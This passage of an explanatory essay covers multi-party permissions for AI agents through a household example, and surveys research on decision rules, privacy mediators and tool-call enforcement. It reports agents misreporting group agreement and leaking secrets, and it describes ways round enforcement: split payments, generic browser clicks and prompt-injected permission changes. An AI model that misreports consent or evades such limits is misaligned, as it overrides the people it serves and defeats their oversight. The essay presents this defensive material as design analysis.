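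The sofa dispute can also be written as a game form. Each owner may consent or refuse, and the sofa goes to Dina only if all three consent. These rights never contradict each other, and because Ben refuses, Dina doesn't get the sofa. But a rule that gives Dina the sofa if two of the three consent is equally consistent. The 1992 paper doesn't address how society should decide which strategies to allow. In later work, Suzumura proposes that people rank whole systems of rights, taking into account both the outcomes and the way people reach them, and he argues that Sen's conflict can return at that stage. The sofa's owners disagree about which of the two versions to use, so they still need a decision rule.

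### Training a model on many people's preferences

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Mishra concludes that no democratic version of this method can respect every user's private preferences.

Two raters, A and B, compare three statements about a political party:

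1. The party is fascist.
2. The party is not fascist.
3. The party has a complicated agenda and fits neither description.

A ranks the three statements 3, 1, 2, and B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that individual rights put statement 3 above statement 1 and statement 2 above statement 3, and that this leads to an inconsistency.

These rankings don't produce a cycle. The rights give the order 2, 3, 1, which fits the only preference A and B share, 3 over 1. For a cycle, B would have to rank the statements 1, 2, 3. Both would then prefer 1 to 2, and the result would be 2 > 3 > 1 > 2. But there can't be many raters who most want the model to call the party fascist and would still rather hear that it isn't fascist than get a neutral answer.

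The theorem is sound, so the slip in the example matters less than how Mishra applies the theorem. Sen's rights cover matters that are private to one person, such as the colour of someone's walls. The wording of an answer that a model gives to everybody is more like the sofa, a single thing that several people have an interest in, so it isn't private to either rater. The theorem also proves that no rule works for every conceivable set of preferences, but the preferences of real users may not conflict in the required way. It therefore doesn't follow that any model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect, as Mishra infers.

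Mishra advises building models for particular groups or tasks instead of one model for everybody. This advice is better than the argument for it. If each user receives a separate answer, the answers have the product form, and conflicts of Sen's kind arise only where people care about what the model tells others, as many do with political statements.

### Rights that can all hold at once

Another approach is to define people's rights so that they never conflict. The philosopher Hillel Steiner, in *An Essay on Rights*, requires a set of rights to be compossible, meaning that everyone can exercise their rights at the same time without anyone facing contradictory duties. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* compares this to priority at a road junction, where drivers want to know in advance who goes first so they don't have to stop and argue about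 whose journey matters more.

Whether rights conflict depends on exactly what they contain. If Ana and Ben each have only a privilege to spend the last €500 in their joint account, their rights don't conflict. But if each has a claim that their own €500 payment will succeed, the claims conflict because the account can cover only one payment.

Steiner would guarantee compossibility by giving each person a domain of property rights that overlaps with no one else's. A Cato Institute review of his book explains that one person's right to privacy can conflict with another's right to know or to speak, and then somebody wise has to judge between them. According to the review, exclusive property rights let people pursue the same interests without a judge.

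This would leave Ana's household worse off. If the mailbox and its contents belonged only to Ana, Ben would lose his claim over the payslip in it. He and Ana could split the joint account into two accounts of €3,000 each, but they would lose their common reserve, and one would have to borrow from the other to pay for a €4,000 repair. Separate copies of the inventory would soon differ. The sofa would need a single owner, so two people would have to give up their thirds. In each case, the conflict disappears because someone has lost a right or the flatmates have stopped sharing.

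Complete separation may also be unnecessary. *A Reformulation of the Structure of a Set Compossible Rights* (2019) argues that two actions can overlap without preventing each other, so rights to perform them can overlap too. On moving day, Ana may carry boxes through the hall and Ben may walk through it to work, and both can do so, possibly at the same moment. A specification therefore only has to deal with overlaps where one person's action makes the other's impossible, as with the sofa but not the hall.

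### When the result depends on what others do

Sometimes each person's action looks harmless, and damage occurs only when several people act. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) gives the example of two factories on a river. The fish die if the factories together dump more than 100g of a pollutant in a day. The smaller one can dump up to 60g. A regulation permits the larger one to dump any amount "as long as the fish is not killed".

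An action ensures a result if the result would follow from it whatever the other parties do, and admits a result if the result would follow from it given at least one thing they might do.

| Larger factory dumps | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total | Survival of the fish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20g | 20g | 80g | ensured |
| 40g | 40g | 100g | ensured |
| 60g | 60g | 120g | admitted but not ensured |
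| 100g | 100g | 160g | admitted but not ensured |
| 101g | 101g | 161g | not even admitted |

If the regulation permits only amounts that ensure survival, the limit is 40g, because 40 + 60 = 100 and the fish die only above 100g. If it permits every amount that leaves survival possible, the limit is 100g, and the factory can obey the regulation while the total reaches 160g. For a single agent in a predictable world, the two readings permit the same actions, which may be why people who write rules often don't notice the difference.

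Shi also distinguishes permitting every action of a certain kind from permitting at least one. If a contract requires the larger factory to dump at least 30g, the factory still has a permitted amount that ensures survival, such as 35g. If the contract requires at least 50g, no permitted amount ensures survival, though some admit it. The two distinctions together give four kinds of permission. Shi proves that none can be defined in terms of the other three, so a specification can't include just one and derive the rest.

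The formal version also differs slightly from the regulation. It permits every amount that ensures survival, but it leaves other amounts, such as 60g, undecided rather than forbidding them. To set a limit, the specification must deny by default any amount it doesn't permit.

The stricter reading makes the two factories' rights compossible by dividing the 100g into fixed shares, 60g for the smaller factory and 40g for the larger. Each can then use its whole share without checking on the other. But if the smaller factory dumps only 10g one day, the larger one still has to stop at 40g, so 50g of harmless capacity is wasted. The division also favours the factory that was there first.

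The joint account raises the same problem as the river. Suppose it holds €6,000, rent of €1,500 is due to leave it on 1 March, and Ana tells her agent to pay the other household bills "as long as the rent is covered". If the agent only has to keep it possible for the rent to be paid, it may spend €4,500. But if Ben then pays a €500 bill of his own from the account, only €1,000 is left and the rent payment fails.

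If the agent has to ensure that the rent goes through, it can't pay anything, because Ben could empty the account €500 at a time whatever the agent does. The stricter reading is usable only if Ben's spending is limited. If he promises to spend at most €2,000 before 1 March, the agent can spend €2,500, since 2,500 + 2,000 + 1,500 = 6,000. The bank won't enforce that promise, so the agent should still check the balance before each payment.

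## Choosing a decision rule when several parties have a say

A rule that requires all three owners to agree and a rule that requires only two are both consistent, but Dina would get a different answer under each. Before anyone chooses between them, the agent should check whether it can give Ana what she wants through a different action that affects only her, since that would make a decision rule unnecessary.

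### Changing the action until it separates

Suppose Ana's next landlord asks for three months of bank statements, and the joint account's statements list Ben's purchases. The agent can redact his lines and the running balance and leave the rent payments visible. If Ana wants the furniture inventory in her own folder, the agent can use copy(inventory) instead of move(inventory), which would take it away from Ben and Carla. Ana can't sell the whole sofa, but she can offer Ben her third.

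Sometimes the agent can at least make an action reversible. It could tell Dina that Ana is interested and ask Dina to wait until Friday, which commits nobody. The sale would still affect three owners, but the irreversible step would come only after they have had time to answer.

Each of these changes has its limits. Redaction fails when the recipient needs the sensitive part. For example, a payslip with the income blacked out doesn't prove income. Copying makes things worse when the problem is that someone has the information at all. Dividing the sofa doesn't help Dina, who has no use for a third of it, and if she has to wait until Friday, she may buy another one first.

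Selling a share can also affect people who aren't part of the deal. If Ben buys Ana's third, Carla still owns her third, but Ben now owns two thirds and can outvote her in any vote counted by share.

To check whether a change to its plan has worked, the agent should ask whether the new plan would still affect anyone else's money, data, property or options. Splitting a payment in two, for instance, would affect Ben as much as a single payment.

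### The sofa under seven rules

The sale of the sofa fails this check however the agent words it. The table shows the result of applying seven rules to Dina's offer of €300 and to a higher offer of €330. The first two rules assume that the owners split the price equally.

| Rule | Procedure | €300 | €330 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimity | Sell if all three owners accept | Keep | Keep |
| Majority | Sell if at least two accept | Sell | Sell |
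| Priority to one party | One named owner decides | Sell if it is Ana or Carla, keep if it is Ben | The same |
| Most restrictive preference | Follow whoever wants to permit least | Keep | Keep |
| Compensation | Sell if the price can cover the other owners' losses, and pay them | Keep, €10 short | Sell, with €20 left for Ana |
| Bargaining | The owners negotiate how to split the price | Keep | Sell, if they agree on a split |
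| Referral | The agent explains the offer and the owners decide | Up to them | Up to them |

Unanimity protects Ben completely, and it matches the list of rights. But with an equal split, he will refuse any price below €750, because his third would be less than the €250 he requires. The sofa is worth €310 to the three owners together, so they would turn down offers between €310 and €750 that exceed its value to them.

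Majority voting always produces an answer here, and no single owner can block it. But it ignores how much each person stands to lose. Ana and Carla both gain at any price above €180. At €190, Ana gains about €63 and Carla about €3, but Ben loses about €187, leaving the group €120 worse off. Ana and Carla could also outvote Ben on everything else the three of them share. Being in the majority gives them no power over his property unless he agreed in advance to decide by vote.

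Giving one party priority is quick and predictable. It makes sense when that party has much more at stake than the others, as Ben does with his payslip. For the sofa, though, choosing who has priority decides the outcome, and an agent that works for Ana could easily favor her by default.

Following the most restrictive preference suits personal data. If Ben is willing to show the letting agency an email about his quarrel with Carla, but Carla wants nobody else to see it, the agent doesn't share it. Nobody has to negotiate, and the agent can still share the email later. But the rule gives control to the most cautious person. It also works only when the options can be ranked by how restrictive they are. A morning viewing is no more restrictive than an afternoon one, so the rule can't help Ana and Ben choose a slot.

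A compensation rule allows the sale only if the other owners are paid enough to lose nothing. Ben needs €250 and Carla needs €60, a total of €310. Dina's €300 is €10 short, so the sofa stays. At €330, the agent can pay them both in full and leave Ana €20. The agent has to actually make these payments, because if it split the €330 equally, Ben would be €140 worse off even though the total gains would exceed the losses.

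This rule depends on everyone reporting honestly what the sofa is worth to them. If Ben claims that it is worth €270 to him, he gets Ana's €20 as well. If he claims €280, the sale falls through and nobody gets paid. The result can also look unfair to Ana, who owns a third of the sofa but receives 6% of the price because she cares least about keeping it. A property rule protects Ben's share, so he may refuse the €250 offer.

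Bargaining lets the owners settle the split themselves. A sale at €330 gains them €20 in total, and dividing that gain equally gives Ana €6.67, Ben €256.67 and Carla €66.67. They can also bargain over other matters. For example, Ben might keep the sofa and pay Ana's share of the last internet bill, which could suit both of them better than any sale to Dina. The main problem is that bargaining favours whoever can wait longer. Ana is leaving on 1 March, while Ben may be staying. If the agent works for both of them and Ben has told it his lowest price, it must not use that figure to negotiate for Ana.

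Agents usually don't know what people want, and in those cases referral is the obvious choice. It works only if people can do something useful with the question. Jenkins and colleagues list four requirements for human oversight of agents in general: the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating or contesting a decision. A message that only asks "Is it OK to sell the sofa?" meets few of them. A better message would give Ben the price, his share, the deadline and what happens if he doesn't reply. Even then, the three owners may disagree, and they would still need a decision rule.

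### What a veto costs

With three owners, a veto for each is manageable. With more people it soon becomes a serious obstacle. Suppose Ana wants to reserve the courtyard for the van, and her agent asks all 20 households in the building. If each agrees with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that they all agree is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So the request fails almost two times in three, even though each household is very likely to say yes. With three households, all would agree 86% of the time. For all 20 households to agree 90% of the time, each would have to agree about 99.5% of the time.

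Neighbours' answers aren't fully independent. Most would probably accept a short booking and object to a whole weekend, so the chance of agreement may be higher than if they answered independently. But if the agent treats silence as refusal, a few people on holiday are enough to stop the booking.

Vetoes should therefore go to people with a claim over the thing in question, such as Ben, who owns a third of the sofa. A neighbour who merely prefers a clear courtyard should get notice and a chance to suggest another time.

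### Refusing to act is also a choice

An agent that refuses whenever people disagree favours whoever prefers the result of doing nothing, even though refusing may look neutral. In the sofa case, doing nothing is fairly harmless because everyone keeps what they have.

Suppose instead that an electricity bill of €620 is due on Friday from the joint account, and both Ana and Ben must approve the payment. Ana approves it, but Ben thinks the supplier misread the meter and overcharged them by €120. If the agent pays nothing, the supplier will add a late fee, which Ben will have to share. The supplier may eventually cut off the power, which would also leave Carla without electricity, even though she had no vote in the dispute.

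The agent still can't pay the €620 without Ben's agreement. Either account holder may ask the supplier for more time, so the agent can do that for Ana straight away. It can also propose paying the €500 that nobody disputes, but Ben has to agree to this too, because otherwise the agent would be splitting the bill to get round the limit.

Ana and Ben would do better to choose a default for each kind of action before they disagree. For sales, the default could be to keep the item. For bills from named suppliers, it could be to pay in full by the due date and dispute any overcharge afterwards, since the supplier can refund it. If the bank accepts standing approvals, Ben can give his in advance. The specification should then include, for every "ask", a deadline and what the agent does if it passes without an answer.

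### Photos of several people

Researchers have studied this kind of disagreement most closely over photos on social media. A group photo affects everyone in it, but most sites let only the uploader choose who sees it. *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (Such and Criado, 2015) reviews several alternatives. One gives everyone in the photo a veto. Another uses auctions, which people find hard to follow. A third offers several ways to combine people's preferences, but the uploader alone chooses which one to use.

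Earlier research had found that people usually try to accommodate one another over photos. Such and Criado therefore designed a mediator, a piece of software that estimates how willing each person is to give way. It first compares everyone's sharing settings. If two people disagree about whether someone may see the photo, it holds the photo back and estimates each person's willingness to change their answer:

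W = ½ × [(δ − I) / (δ + I) + (δ − S) / (δ + S)]

S is an estimate of how sensitive the photo is for that person, judged by how close a friend has to be before they will share it, and I is an estimate of how much they care about this particular viewer. δ is the maximum closeness score, which is 5 in the example below. W runs from 0 to 1, and the mediator treats anything up to 0.5 as low.

It then proposes an answer for each disputed viewer:

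1. If everyone's willingness is high, follow the majority, with an extra vote for the uploader if there is a tie.
2. If people with low willingness disagree with each other, don't share.
3. If the people with low willingness all want the same thing, do what they want.

In the worked example, Alice and Bob appear in a photo together. Bob would show it to Eve and Frank, and Alice would show it to neither. Alice's settings give S = 2, and for Eve, I = 1. Her willingness to let Eve see the photo is therefore ½ × (4/6 + 3/7) ≈ 0.55, which counts as high. Eve is one of Bob's closest friends, and his willingness to exclude her is only 0.34, so the mediator proposes to show her the photo. For Frank, Alice's willingness is 0.43 and Bob's is 0.71, so it proposes to leave him out. (Applying the paper's definitions to its own data gives Bob 0.38 and 0.67, but this doesn't change either result.)

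To test the mediator, Such and Criado recruited 50 people and gave each ten scenarios. Participants imagined being a particular person in a photo and chose who should see it. The software then displayed a disagreement with others in the photo about one viewer, and participants said whether they would give way. The mediator predicted their behaviour more often than existing methods.

The evidence supports the idea that no fixed rule suits every photo, but it is limited because the photos were of other people and the disagreements were invented, so participants lost nothing by giving way. The mediator asks everyone to accept its proposal, because even a correct prediction isn't consent. If anyone refuses, the people involved have to settle the disagreement themselves.

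Software can also do the bargaining. Such and Rovatsos (2014), in *Privacy Policy Negotiation in Social Media*, argue that simply merging people's preferences can leave them dissatisfied, and propose automated negotiation to find a compromise. The work grows exponentially with the number of possible viewers, and 20 viewers already make more than a million possible audiences. The paper's shortcuts made the negotiation fast enough for a real social network, with results close to the best possible. By contrast, Ana's household has only two options for the sofa, and the hard part is finding out what it is worth to Ben.

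### Whether language models can follow a rule for several users

An agent in a group chat has to apply whatever rule the group has chosen. Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested how well 26 models do this in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026). They point out that developers train most models on conversations with one user. When several people write to an agent, the software usually combines their messages into a single user's turn, with the sender's name before each message.

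The study has three scenarios, all set in invented workplaces.

- Conflicting instructions. A chief executive tells the agent to halt work on a new model, and an engineer tells it to continue. The agent has to accept the right requests, with the more senior person prevailing in a conflict, and then carry them out.
- Access control. The agent guards something confidential, such as a salary database, and has a list of who may see it. Other people try to talk their way in, for example by pretending to have authorisation.
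- Scheduling. The agent has to find a meeting time that suits everyone who must attend. In half the cases, people reveal some of their constraints only when asked.

The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the models.

| Model | Accepts the right requests | Carries them out | Refuses unauthorised people | Serves authorised people | Finds a valid time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
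| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 54.2 | 34.5 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 22.9 |

The best models are good at working out whose instruction prevails, but they carry out instructions less reliably when users' requests conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.2 when the requests were compatible and 86.8 when they conflicted.

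In the access-control scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never disclosed anything to the wrong person, but it failed to serve authorised people about 40% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful but less secure. Its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. An older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave an unauthorised person a secret session ID while telling them that direct access was prohibited.

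Scheduling was the hardest task. In one transcript, Llama 3 70B proposes Wednesday at 10:30. Rupert, who has to attend, replies that he has critical maintenance then and can only do 11:00 or 14:00. The model then writes that everyone agrees on 10:30 and finalises the meeting. Success also fell as groups grew from two people towards twenty.

Yang and colleagues reran the scheduling task on four older models with the same calendars and constraints, but had a single organiser answer for everybody. Success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. The difficulty therefore seems to come mostly from keeping track of several people who each speak for themselves, and less from finding a time that fits.

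The problem with Rupert's treatment could also arise with the sofa. An agent that asks three owners in a group chat could report that Ben agreed when he didn't. Ordinary software can easily record and count the owners' answers, so the model shouldn't do either. The model can still write the messages and explain the offer.

Filtering requests before the model sees them is less dependable. When the researchers kept only requests from the most senior people, GPT-4o-mini's score for carrying out instructions rose by 15 points, but Qwen3-30B's didn't improve, perhaps because the filter also removed useful context.

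All of this tests whether models obey a rule they are given. The researchers stress that they ranked people by seniority for convenience in the benchmark and do not recommend it as a rule. They think authority in a real deployment should come from explicit sources such as ownership, delegation and consent. Ana, Ben and Carla have no chief executive, so their agent needs those sources from the start.

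### Building permission from several people's statements

Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), in *JustAct*, describe a system that works from such sources. It is for organisations that share sensitive data and have no common boss. Each participant publishes signed-off statements of fact or policy in a formal language, and whoever wants to act has to assemble the statements that justify the action. The test has three parts:

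permitted(action) = sourced ∧ based ∧ valid

An action is sourced if the participants it cites made the statements it attributes to them. It is based if it cites an agreement that is in force. It is valid if the cited statements and the agreement together don't imply an error.

The main example is an invented story about two real Dutch organisations, the St. Antonius hospital and the research institute SURF. Amy, a data scientist, wants to know how many patients the hospital has. Under the agreement, whoever controls data must authorise each use of it and of anything computed from it.

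1. SURF states that it provides a program for counting entries.
2. Amy states a task: run this program on the hospital's patient list and produce a number.
3. The hospital states that the list exists and that it controls the list.
4. The hospital would rather not let anyone else handle the list. It states that it will run Amy's task, and it authorises itself to read the list for that purpose.
5. The hospital cites all these statements and the agreement. They imply no error, so it may run the task and save the number.
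6. Amy wants to read the number. To show that it exists, she cites the hospital's statements. But these also show that the number comes from data the hospital controls, and the hospital hasn't authorised her. The agreement therefore implies an error, and she has to wait. She can't write the authorisation herself, because the system attaches the author's name to every statement.
7. The hospital decides that a bare total isn't sensitive and authorises Amy to read it. She adds this statement to the others, the error disappears, and she may read the number.

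A troublemaker called Dan states that he controls the patient list. His statement has no effect because nobody needs to cite it. The hospital's claim is harder to avoid because it is part of the same statement that establishes that the list exists.

Dan's failure shows how to write such an agreement. The person who wants to act chooses which statements to cite, and will naturally leave out the unhelpful ones. If the flatmates' agreement forbade a sale when an owner objects, Ana's agent could get around it by not citing Ben's objection. The agreement should instead require the agent to cite a statement of consent from each owner before selling.

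Statements can also be conditional. The hospital later authorises certain uses by highly trusted organisations in advance, and SURF can then read the patient data without a new decision. Ben could likewise state that he consents to any sale that pays him at least €250, and Carla to any that pays her at least €60. This applies the compensation rule, with each owner naming their own price. If Dina offers €330, Ana's agent can cite both statements and sell the sofa without asking anyone again. If she offers €300, no split of the price satisfies both Ben and Carla, so the agent can't justify the sale.

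Esterhuyse and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that new statements can't retroactively turn a permitted action into a violation. Participants can also replace the agreement, which changes what they may do from then on but doesn't affect past actions. In one scenario, an administrator who suspects a leak withdraws every agreement, and nobody may act until the administrator restores one.

This certainty has a drawback, because statements are permanent too. If Ben changes his mind about the €250, he can't retract his consent, so he should limit it to a particular sale when he writes it. JustAct also has no rule about who may pass statements on. In the hospital's case, one statement names three patients, and SURF could forward it to Dan without breaking any rule. In Ben's case, Ana's agent learns the lowest price he will take from his statement, so he shouldn't expect a higher offer.

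## Writing the specification as rules a system can enforce

Ben has consented to any sale of the sofa that pays him at least €250. Software can enforce that condition only if it can tell, before a tool call runs, whether the call would sell the sofa and how much Ben would receive. The €500 limit and the agreement on household bills must be checkable in the same way, so someone has to translate all three into terms that appear in the tool calls or in the system's records of those calls.

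### What counts as one action

A rule can describe an action in more or less detail.

| Level | Example for the joint account | What it still permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool name | Allow pay | Any amount to anyone |
| Tool with arguments | Allow pay up to €500 | The same €450 payment twice |
| Sequence of calls | Allow pay if this payment and earlier ones for the same bill total at most €500 | Little, if the system can recognise the same bill |

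The system can enforce some rules by checking only the tool's name. If Ana never wants her agent to delete mail, the system can block delete_email whatever the arguments are. Most of the household's rules also depend on the arguments, because a payment to the electricity supplier and a payment to a concert hall use the same tool.

All three levels assume that the name and arguments reveal what a call does, but this is true less and less often. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified the 177,436 public tools that Surapani and colleagues mention. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, instead of only reading or analysing data, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, although they make up only about 14% of the published tools.

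These figures are rough. A download shows that somebody installed a tool, not that an agent used it, and Stein could match download counts to only a fifth of the servers that host the tools. A language model classified the tools, and human checkers agreed with its labels for general-purpose tools 72% of the time.

An agent with a general-purpose tool can get around a list of forbidden actions. If the specification forbids accept_offer(sofa), an agent that controls a browser can call click(640, 412) instead, and the button at that point may accept Dina's offer for the sofa. The rule doesn't apply, because the agent never called accept_offer. Blocking every click would prevent this, but the agent could then hardly use a website.

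Ana's agent should therefore use narrow tools wherever they exist. If the marketplace offers separate calls for changing a price, messaging a buyer and accepting an offer, the specification can treat each one differently. Narrow tools for payments are becoming easier to find. Stein counted 47 public servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Where the agent has to use a browser, it can fill in the page and leave a person to press the last button.

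Stein treats tools that take actions as a larger source of risk than tools that only read data. This is reasonable for fraud or deleted databases, but protecting Ben's payslip also requires rules for tools that read.

### Rules for a single call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks every tool call against written rules before it runs. Each rule has four parts:

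- an effect, either allow or forbid
- the tool it applies to
- conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum amount or a list of recipients
- a fallback for blocked calls, which can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent tries something else

Three such rules could govern the joint account.

| Effect | Tool | Conditions | Fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| forbid | pay | joint account, amount above €500 | ask |
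| allow | pay | joint account, recipient is the electricity, water or internet supplier | – |
| allow | pay | joint account, recipient is the van firm, amount at most €450 | – |

When the agent proposes a call, Progent takes these steps:

1. It selects the rules for that tool.
2. It tests the forbid rules. If one matches, the call doesn't run and the fallback applies.
3. It tests the allow rules. If one matches, the call runs.
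4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

The system allows pay(€60, electricity supplier) but asks before allowing pay(€620, electricity supplier). It blocks pay(€35, concert hall) because no rule mentions concert halls.

Once Ben has approved the €900 deposit for Ana's next flat, adding a rule that allows it would have no effect, because the forbid rule still comes first. Somebody has to add an exception to the forbid rule for this landlord and this amount, and remove it after the payment.

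Progent can also combine rules from several sources, such as the operator and the household. It checks them in order of priority, moving to the next set only if the higher one neither allows nor forbids the call. This differs from the intersection rule for authority, under which each party can only remove permissions. If the operator's rules allow all payments up to €2,000, Progent allows a €35 concert ticket without checking the household's rules. An operator can get an intersection by writing only forbid rules, such as "forbid payments above €2,000", and leaving everything else to the household.

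Few people would write rules for every task, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new rules permit any call that the old ones did not. If they don't, the system adopts them automatically; otherwise, the change needs approval.

Suppose Ana asks for van quotes and then picks a firm. The model can restrict the agent's messages to that firm without anyone's approval. If a stranger's email tricks the model into proposing to allow payments to the stranger, the solver detects the added permission, and the change waits for approval.

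Shi and colleagues tested this against prompt injection. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, travel and office tasks, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that task completion was maintained, with a marginal drop for some models. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The system approved every added permission automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and only 6% of the proposed changes added a permission and needed a decision.

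Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules stopped these attacks too.

The results are good evidence that such rules stop outsiders, but they don't show that the rules would protect Ben, because the tests assume that the user's own request is harmless. If Ana asks her agent to send Ben's payslip to a letting agency, a model that drafts rules from her request will probably write rules that permit it. In the AgentDojo tests, the researchers also allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start. That makes sense as a defence against outsiders, but those tools could include a search of Ana's mailbox.

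### Two payments of €450

Rules like these don't stop the agent from paying the removal firm's €900 bill in two payments of €450. If the household allows payments of up to €500 to this firm, both pass, because Progent's conditions check only the arguments of the current call. Progent's model could withdraw permission to pay the firm again after the first payment, and the solver would accept this at once, but Ben is then protected only if the model makes this change.

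A rule with memory is more reliable:

allow pay(x, bill) if x + paid(bill) ≤ 500; otherwise ask Ben

Here, paid(bill) is the total already paid towards the bill. For the first payment, 450 + 0 = 450, so the agent may pay. For the second, 450 + 450 = 900, so the system asks Ben.

Somebody still has to define which payments belong together.

| Payments added together | How a split could still pass | What it blocks by mistake |
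| --- | --- | --- |
| Same bill number | The agent enters two different numbers | Very little |
| Same recipient within 30 days | The firm has two bank accounts | Two separate €300 bills from one supplier |
| Everything from the account in a month | The halves fall in different months | Most bills after the first few |

Grouping by recipient seems best for this household. Ben will occasionally get an unnecessary question, but the agent can't bypass the grouping by typing a different number.

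The record also has to be complete. If Ana paid the first €450 herself through the bank's app, a record of only the agent's calls would miss that payment, so the system should use the bank's list of transactions. The total will also be too low if two agents check it before either of their payments appears. To prevent this, the system should add each payment to the total before sending it, and subtract it if the payment fails. Ordinary software can do all of this, so the model doesn't need to keep count.

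### Rules for a path of calls

Whether a tool call is harmful can depend on which earlier call led to it. Reading a stranger's email is usually fine, and so is sending a file, but sending a file because a stranger's email asked for it may not be.

Mandatory access control, an idea from operating systems, applies central rules that individual users and programs can't override. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts it in a system called SEAgent. As the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph with a point for each user, agent, tool call and database, and arrows showing where information passes between them. Each tool has labels that describe what it does, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is personal or comes from an unchecked source.

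A rule names a pattern in this graph. The main rule against hijacking has three lines:

- Goal: deny
- Path: tool A → anything → tool B
- Rule: A returns unchecked content from outside, and B writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity

If a stranger emails Ana to ask for the latest payslip, the agent's calls form the path read_email → agent → send_email. With suitable labels, this path matches the pattern, and SEAgent blocks the second call without anyone having to recognise the email as an attack.

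But the path is the same when an honest letting agency asks for Ana's own payslip. SEAgent labels tools, so one label covers everything that read_email returns, whether it is Ben's payslip or a pizza menu. The reader labels for individual documents are more precise and can record that Ben has released a document.

A path rule can also catch the split payment. The rule could set the goal "ask" for the path pay → anything → pay when both recipients are the removal firm. This requires no change to SEAgent, but it would also trigger a question for two payments of €20, because SEAgent's rules compare labels and text and don't add up amounts.

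SEAgent also clears its graph after each round (one user request and the agent's work on it). Otherwise, an old web search could make a later, unrelated request look suspicious. But if the agent pays the first €450 in one round and the second in the next, the new graph may not include the first payment. A memory component can restore earlier steps, but a language model chooses which ones are relevant.

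Two other design choices make SEAgent less strict than its name suggests. It allows any call that matches no rule, so a call that cancels Ana's insurance would go through if no rule covered insurance. And when a rule's goal is "ask", the user can choose "Always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent rule that takes priority over the others, much like the setting that surprised Matt Robb.

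Ji and colleagues report that no attack on AgentDojo or another benchmark succeeded against an agent protected by SEAgent, while 39% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. On ordinary tasks, the protected agent did slightly better than the unprotected one when a task needed one tool, but worse when it needed two, with 71% of tool calls correct compared with 79%. With the memory component switched on, the protected agent got 50% of tool calls right on two-tool tasks, and the unprotected agent got 74%. SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled as unchecked content.

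The zero result depends on correct labels. In these tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. An operator with thousands of tools would have to repeat this process as the tools change.

### Where the rules come from

People can write rules directly, or a model can compile them from plain language or predict them from the user's request. Ana and Ben's agreement to use the joint account only for household bills shows the difference.

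| Source | What happens | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People write the rules | Ana and Ben list the permitted recipients | It takes effort, and they may forget some |
| A model compiles plain language | They write "household bills only", and the model produces the list | The model may misunderstand, though they can check the list |
| A model predicts the rules | Ana writes "get us ready to move out", and the model guesses which payments this requires | Her request doesn't mention the agreement |

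Prediction takes the least effort and works well for finding out what a task needs, but it is a poor way to identify other people's rights, because the requester may not mention those rights and may prefer to ignore them.

Handwritten rules are not always safer than reviewing an agent's actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day. Rules the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. People apparently aren't very good at predicting what an agent will do wrong.

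For a household, compiled rules look like the best compromise. Ana and Ben can write their agreement in a sentence, and both can read the resulting list of rules before it takes effect. Predicted rules can then narrow the agent's permissions further for each task.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 research systems that let permissions vary from user to user. They looked for low user effort, a formal specification and deterministic enforcement, which always makes the same decision about the same call. Twelve systems aimed for low effort, eleven had formal specifications, and twelve had deterministic enforcement. According to the survey, none fully combined all three.

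The gap may be narrower than this suggests. In their survey, Michael and Roesner list one system, FORGE, under all three headings because it compiles plain language into formal rules that ordinary software enforces. They also classify an August 2025 version of Progent as relying on user-written rules, but in the current version a model drafts them. Their other findings are harder to dispute. None of the 21 systems had formally verified enforcement code, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

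For Ben, the most important gap is in the threats these systems cover. Nearly all the systems that define a threat expect it to come from outside content, a faulty tool or the agent's own mistakes. Michael and Roesner found only one that considers a malicious user among several. Most of these designs also don't cover a user like Ana, who means no harm but asks for something that isn't hers to give.

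### Asking the user

Commercial agents rely much more on asking the user for approval. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested five: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval before every action that needed a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.

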